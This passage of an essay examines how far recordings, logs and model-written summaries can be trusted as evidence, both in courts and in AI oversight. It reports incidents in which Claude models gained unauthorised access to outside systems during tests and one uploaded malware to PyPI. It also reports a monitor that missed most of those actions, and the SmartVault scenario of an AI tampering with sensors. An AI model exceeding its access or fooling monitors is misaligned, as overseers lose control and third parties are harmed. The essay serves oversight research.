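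Investigators looking for fakes can miss small changes too. The verification expert Henk van Ess calls a picture "hybrid AI" if it is almost entirely authentic but has one altered detail, such as a badge on a soldier's uniform. He says in *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) that automated detectors and traditional detective work are each likely to fail when used alone. The usual remedy is to compare the picture with other footage of the same event, but there may be no other footage of something as ordinary as a parked car.

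### Measuring the errors

Measuring error rates for processed recordings in real cases would do more to settle this disagreement than further argument about deepfakes. Under both Rule 702 and the Canadian guidance, judges should consider how reliable a method is, but there is little evidence on how reliably phones capture small text when zoomed in.

A laboratory could start by photographing known plates with unmodified phones at a range of distances and light levels, and count characters that are clear but wrong separately from unreadable ones. If the true error rate were 1% per plate, a tester would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 300 plates, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 300 plates without an error would be reasonable evidence that the rate was below 1% in those conditions. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 plates without an error.

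Laboratory rates can't show how often such pictures matter or whether courts catch the mistakes. To find out, researchers would need a sample of closed cases in which a processed recording supplied an important detail and independent evidence, such as the recovered car, later established the truth. The sample would have to include guilty pleas and cases in which nobody challenged the recording, because adversarial testing can't correct a detail that goes unchallenged. Habgood-Coote's confidence in social practice would look justified if lawyers and judges had caught most of the wrong details. If wrong details had got through about as easily as correct ones, courts would have been relying on the camera rather than on social practice.

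## Does the answer hold when recordings are used to oversee AI?

A court that doubts a plate number can sometimes look for the car, but people who oversee AI systems often have only records, because the work happened inside computers over many hours with nobody watching. In one run that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, investigated in 2026, a model took nearly 1,900 actions. The records differ a good deal in what they can prove.

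| Record | Good evidence of | Leaves open | Where a learned model can come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | What a model read and wrote, including its commands | Why it acted, and what the commands did elsewhere | Summaries, automated review |
| System log | Which programs ran and when | What the activity was for | Summaries, automated review |
| Screen recording | What the screen displayed | Anything the software did without displaying it | Compression, captions |
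| Robot video | Movements in front of the lens | Anything outside the frame | Noise removal, compression |
| Data-centre camera | People and equipment coming and going | What the chips were computing | Enhancement, automatic alerts |

### What a log records

When an AI agent issues a command, ordinary software writes the command and the time to a file. A different command would have left a different line, whatever anyone believed, and the software doesn't use a learned prior to write it. A log can be incomplete, and someone can alter it later, but an intact log is probably better evidence of which command a model issued than any photograph is of a plate number.

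Logs of an AI agent's actions are awkward for the view that recordings owe their standing as evidence to seeing. Someone reading a log is likely to confuse two commands that are spelled alike, rather than two that do similar things, so a log fails Walton's condition about confusion, as his printing machine does. We don't see an agent's actions through its log, yet the log is excellent evidence of them. The information view handles this case easily. Habgood-Coote could add that a log remains good evidence only if people set up the logging properly, store the files and stop the agent from writing to them.

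A transcript also contains the model's own statements. If a model writes "I ran all the tests", the transcript is nearly conclusive evidence that it wrote those words, but the claim itself is only as reliable as the model. The test command and its output should appear elsewhere in the same file. The file therefore contains both something like testimony and the backstop that Rini wants for checking it, and a hurried reader can easily mistake one for the other because they look alike.

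A model may also be unable to verify its own transcript. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) tested whether models can detect a sentence inserted into their chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes as it works. When the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the preceding text, detection was worse than chance. Asking a model whether its transcript is accurate is therefore a poor substitute for protecting the file.

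### What Anthropic inferred from its transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident. In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

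The transcripts were good evidence of what the models did. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository for Python programs, and 15 outside systems installed it. Even with this evidence, Anthropic had to correct its account soon after publication. PyPI had removed the software in less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and in another incident a model had got into one neighbouring system, not several.

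Establishing what the models believed was much harder. The July report said they appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they had written in their chains of thought. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

One reason was a comparison between Mythos 5 during the incident and separate copies of the same model. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of actions. In 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't address the question. Anthropic then showed fresh copies the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the history of the run, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The gap was smaller for an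 unreleased research model, which read 31% of the evidence as real while deliberating about whether its surroundings were real, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

The researchers also restarted the Mythos 5 run from chosen points with edited evidence. At one point, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replies saying it might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet the model went ahead about as often as before. It dropped its original plan only after an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs. So although the log reliably recorded that the model wrote "this is a simulation", that statement was weak evidence of why it acted.

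Follow-up questions didn't settle the matter. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into paragraphs of plain language. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, the tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. But this tool can also invent details, as the researchers acknowledge. They treat its result as weak support and trust the reasoning text and the follow-up answers more, mainly because they have more experience interpreting those.

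I think the September conclusion, that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, is well supported. It is still unclear whether it also privately recognized that this reading was wrong. The experiments with edited evidence matter most here because they don't depend on the model's description of itself.

### When a model reads the log first

People rarely read the raw log of a long run. They read a summary or wait for an alert, usually from a model. A summary can make the log easier to follow, much as brightening helps with a dark photograph, but it can also add plausible details that were never recorded, as a generative zoom does. If agents nearly always run the tests before finishing, a model that has learned this pattern may write "all tests passed" even when the log is unclear. The summary will usually be right, but the runs where it is wrong are the ones a reviewer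 needs to know about.

Language models do add invented details to accounts of recordings. Whisper has made up whole sentences, and a British witness statement gave "average height" to a woman nobody had described. With logs, I worry more about omissions. A reviewer can check a suspicious sentence by looking for the log lines that support it, particularly if the summary links to them, but nothing in the summary shows what was left out. If only one action in a run of 2,000 matters, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 5% chance of seeing it.

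Condensing a record can also change what its reader concludes. When a run gets too long for a model to process, software replaces the earlier part with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Just before the second compaction in the Mythos 5 run, the model almost never acknowledged, when asked, that its actions might affect real systems. Just afterwards, it did so about 40% of the time. Anthropic notes the increase but doesn't explain it. The shorter record seems to have moved the model closer to the truth, though nobody designed it to do that.

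Automated search has the same weakness as a summary, because people see only what it brings up. For its July report, Anthropic used a model to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some runs that had also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while gathering files for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and the fourth incident was among them. This lends some support to Habgood-Coote's view, because preparing for an outside review turned up runs the automated search had missed.

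Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. This is only partly reassuring, because if Claude tends to misread a certain kind of incident when causing it, another copy may misread it when reviewing the transcript.

Something similar happened when Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because mentions of a simulation in the transcript led it to treat them as permitted. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, leaving only the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about half. In the research model's case, however, the monitor would probably have missed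 the incident if the model had not itself described the harm. It would be sensible to run a monitor on transcripts both with and without the model's reasoning.

### Checks that fail together

Adding a second check is the obvious remedy, and how much it helps depends on whether the checks fail on the same cases. Suppose each misses a share p of incidents, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. The share that both miss is

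$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each check misses 5% of incidents and the misses are independent, both miss 0.25%, or one incident in 400. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss about 2.6%, or one in 38. The second check then roughly halves the number of missed incidents, while an independent one would divide it by twenty.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for leading models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

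More judges help less than one might hope. A standard measure of how many independent judges n correlated ones are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five smaller open models two styles of instruction. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the average of their ten votes was about as precise as that of 3.5 independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges would be more precise than two independent ones. This doesn't measure how often a majority will be right, but it is a good reason to be wary of counting votes. In up to 28% of the comparisons, treating every vote as independent made one system look significantly better than another when a proper test showed no significant difference.

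The evidence is mixed on whether using a monitor from another company provides independence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choice. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, and models used as judges tended to be too generous to weaker models from their own family. But more accurate models made more similar errors even when they came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found hardly any difference by company, with correlations of 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different companies.

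*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that this similarity grows with capability, so the checks may become less independent as people rely on them more. Changing the type of judge may not be enough either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of automated judge.

Mixing strong and weak models did reduce the overlap. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and the smaller open ones. But a mixed panel of eleven got 91.5% of one set right by majority vote, slightly less than the 93.3% that the three leading models got on their own, because the weaker judges made many more mistakes. None of these studies measured errors in summarising logs, so 0.5 is a reasonable figure only for a worked example.

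The Mythos 5 case suggests that who made the checker may matter less than what the checker reads. The fresh copies had the same maker and training as the model in the incident, and they got most of the evidence right because they couldn't see its history. The Opus 4.8 monitor was a different model, but it read that history and went wrong as a result. One incident can't establish a general rule, but a company could easily act on this by giving at least one monitor only the commands and results.

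A similar overlap can arise with physical recordings. If a robot steers by the same camera that reviewers watch, a dirty lens can hide an obstacle from both. A separate wall camera with a different lens and software would be less likely to miss the obstacle at the same time.

### The SmartVault problem

So far the checks have failed together by accident or because they shared evidence, but an AI system might also cause them to fail together. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show if the AI system carries out a given plan, and a search picks a plan whose predicted pictures look good. The plans may be too complicated for people to follow. Some keep the diamond safe, while others lose it but leave the cameras showing a diamond.

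The system can deceive people without being programmed to, because it succeeds by its own measure whenever the picture looks right. Suppose its search finds 120 plans that will leave a diamond on the screen, and the diamond is gone in 20 of them. If the system picks one at random, the odds that the diamond is safe are 5 to 1. If a cleverer thief leaves only 10 plans that really protect the diamond, while the 20 false ones still produce the right picture, the odds fall to 1 to 2, but the screen looks the same. We learn nothing new from seeing a diamond on the screen, because the system selects only plans that end with one there.

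The camera may be working perfectly and use no learned prior. The picture still depends on the light that reached the sensor but, as with a signed photograph of a screen, not on the fact that people care about. Ordinary cameras are trustworthy partly because cars and burglars have limited control over what the camera receives. The SmartVault removes that limit without any invented detail, so a record of what the image software changed wouldn't help.

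A second camera may rule out some of the false plans. If it exposed 15 of the 20, the odds would improve from 1:2 to 2:1. But a more capable system may find other plans that look right on both cameras, and the people watching won't know how many there are.

Hiding the extra camera seems better but might also fail, as the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains. Part of the system is meant to learn to answer questions such as "is the diamond safe?" truthfully, but it could instead learn to predict what a person would conclude from the available pictures. The two kinds of answer would match in every case that people could check. If the system works out that another camera exists, it can include that camera in its prediction. Asking what an imaginary camera would have shown doesn't clearly help, because the system might have found and interfered with that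 camera as well. If an AI designs a new test of the vault, people have to trust both the AI's design and the instruments that carry it out.

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* is more optimistic about hidden sensors, because faking their readings takes resources and a planner that gains nothing from those readings has no reason to fake them. Hidden sensors would then probably be enough to catch tampering by the planner itself, though not by an outside thief who wants to fool everyone. I find this convincing as long as the hidden readings never affect what the system learns. If developers repeatedly check the hidden camera and adjust the system in response, they gradually train the system to produce good readings on that camera too.

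The two sides disagree less than it seems. The Alignment Research Center claims only that such failures are possible, and grants that extra sensors may work in practice. More cameras can't guarantee against these failures in every future system, but someone running a warehouse robot today should probably install them.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of text examples for testing whether such tampering can be detected. Each example comes with several imperfect checks on whether something good happened. In one set, the examples are short programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault holding a diamond, and three checks then test whether the diamond is still there. Sometimes all three come back positive although the diamond is gone. The task is to tell these cases from real successes, using only simple examples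 in which the checks are known to be right and harder ones that aren't labeled with the correct answer.

One of the better methods trained a detector on the model's internal activity in the harder cases where the checks disagreed, since disagreement suggests that something interfered with at least one check. The researchers then applied the detector to cases where all the checks agreed. This method beat simple ones on three of the four collections, including the vault. On the fourth, where the task was to tell whether a program that passed its tests was correct, no method did much better than the simple ones.

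These are old results from small models, and Roger and colleagues wrote the interference into most of the examples by hand, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current system could hide anything. They do suggest a modest reason to keep several sensors. Even a system that can falsify the readings from all of them may not succeed every time, and a failed attempt leaves readings that don't match.

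### Cameras in nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a version of this problem for decades, because the country that runs a plant may have a motive to falsify the recordings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras to check whether plants operate as declared, including during operations such as refuelling that can take weeks. By an older count, it had over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals in place worldwide. The equipment has to work unattended. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) gives the example of an inspector who is away for three months, and says inspectors must be able to recognise falsified data.

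*Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* (Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, 2014) explains how the cameras meet this requirement. A sealed housing shows signs of interference if anyone opens it, and the electronics sign the picture close to the sensor, broadly as Apple began doing in phones twelve years later. A signature can't detect a scene faked in front of the lens, but placing cameras so that each has another in view partly addresses this.

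Talbot was pleased when a clock face in a photograph showed the hour, but Baldwin and colleagues note that a clock is of limited use to an inspector because its owner can set it to any time. They proposed shining small spots of light on the scene in an unpredictable pattern and checking that the spots appear in the picture. A recording made earlier wouldn't contain the right pattern. They had tested the lights only on a laboratory bench and still had to automate the checking.

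For overseeing AI, the inspectors' most useful practice is combining devices that fail for different reasons. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists a newly approved arrangement of this sort at a spent fuel storage site in Brazil. A power cut might stop a camera, but a broken seal would still show that someone had opened a container. The failures of a seal and a camera are probably much closer to independent than those of two language models reading the same log.

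Inspectors also care who makes the recorder. The agency developed its current generation of cameras with other inspectorates, member states and commercial suppliers, and *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014) mentions independent assessments during procurement. An AI company, by contrast, usually makes the model, keeps the logs and builds the monitor. METR's investigation is somewhat closer to the nuclear arrangement, since Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information, but METR still has to rely on records that Anthropic made.

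Even a camera that works perfectly gives inspectors no evidence if they can't collect its memory card. In 2021 the IAEA had to negotiate with Iran before it could service its cameras and install new memory cards, according to UN News' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme* (2021).

These methods would carry over only partly to an agreement between countries or companies to limit AI development. Anthropic says it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing that development. Cameras and seals could help verify that nobody had moved chips out of a data centre, but not whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, because the racks would look the same. Cameras also wouldn't show someone copying a model over a network, whereas nuclear material has to be physically moved out of a building. Inspectors would probably need logs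 of what the chips did, made by equipment that the operator doesn't control, and a way to check those logs without seeing trade secrets.

### Comparing summaries with raw records

Audits could measure whether people can rely on model-written accounts of AI systems' work. An auditor would take a set of runs, have people read the raw logs without seeing the summaries, and then count what each summary invented and what it left out. Inventions and omissions need separate counts, because a summariser could avoid inventing anything by writing very little.

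Randomly chosen runs would measure everyday accuracy well but could easily miss rare disasters. In Anthropic's wider search, about 472 million transcripts never reached the second stage. As with the test photographs of number plates, finding no incidents in a random sample of 3,000 of these would only show that the rate was below about one in 1,000, so there could still be hundreds of thousands of incidents among them.

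Auditors would therefore also have to plant known problems in test runs and see which ones reach the summary. With 1,000 planted problems and two summarisers that each miss 5%, both should miss the same two or three if their errors are independent, and about 26 if the correlation is 0.5. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Repeating the test with summarisers from the same maker, from different makers, and with and without the overseen model's reasoning would show which kind of separation helps.

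The most informative test would compare the decisions reviewers make from summaries with those they make from raw logs. One group would get only the summaries and another only the logs, and both would say which runs they would have stopped. If they stopped the same runs, including those with planted problems, a summary could reasonably stand in for the log. If the group with summaries let through problems that the other group caught, it would have been accepting a model's account of what happened without checking it.
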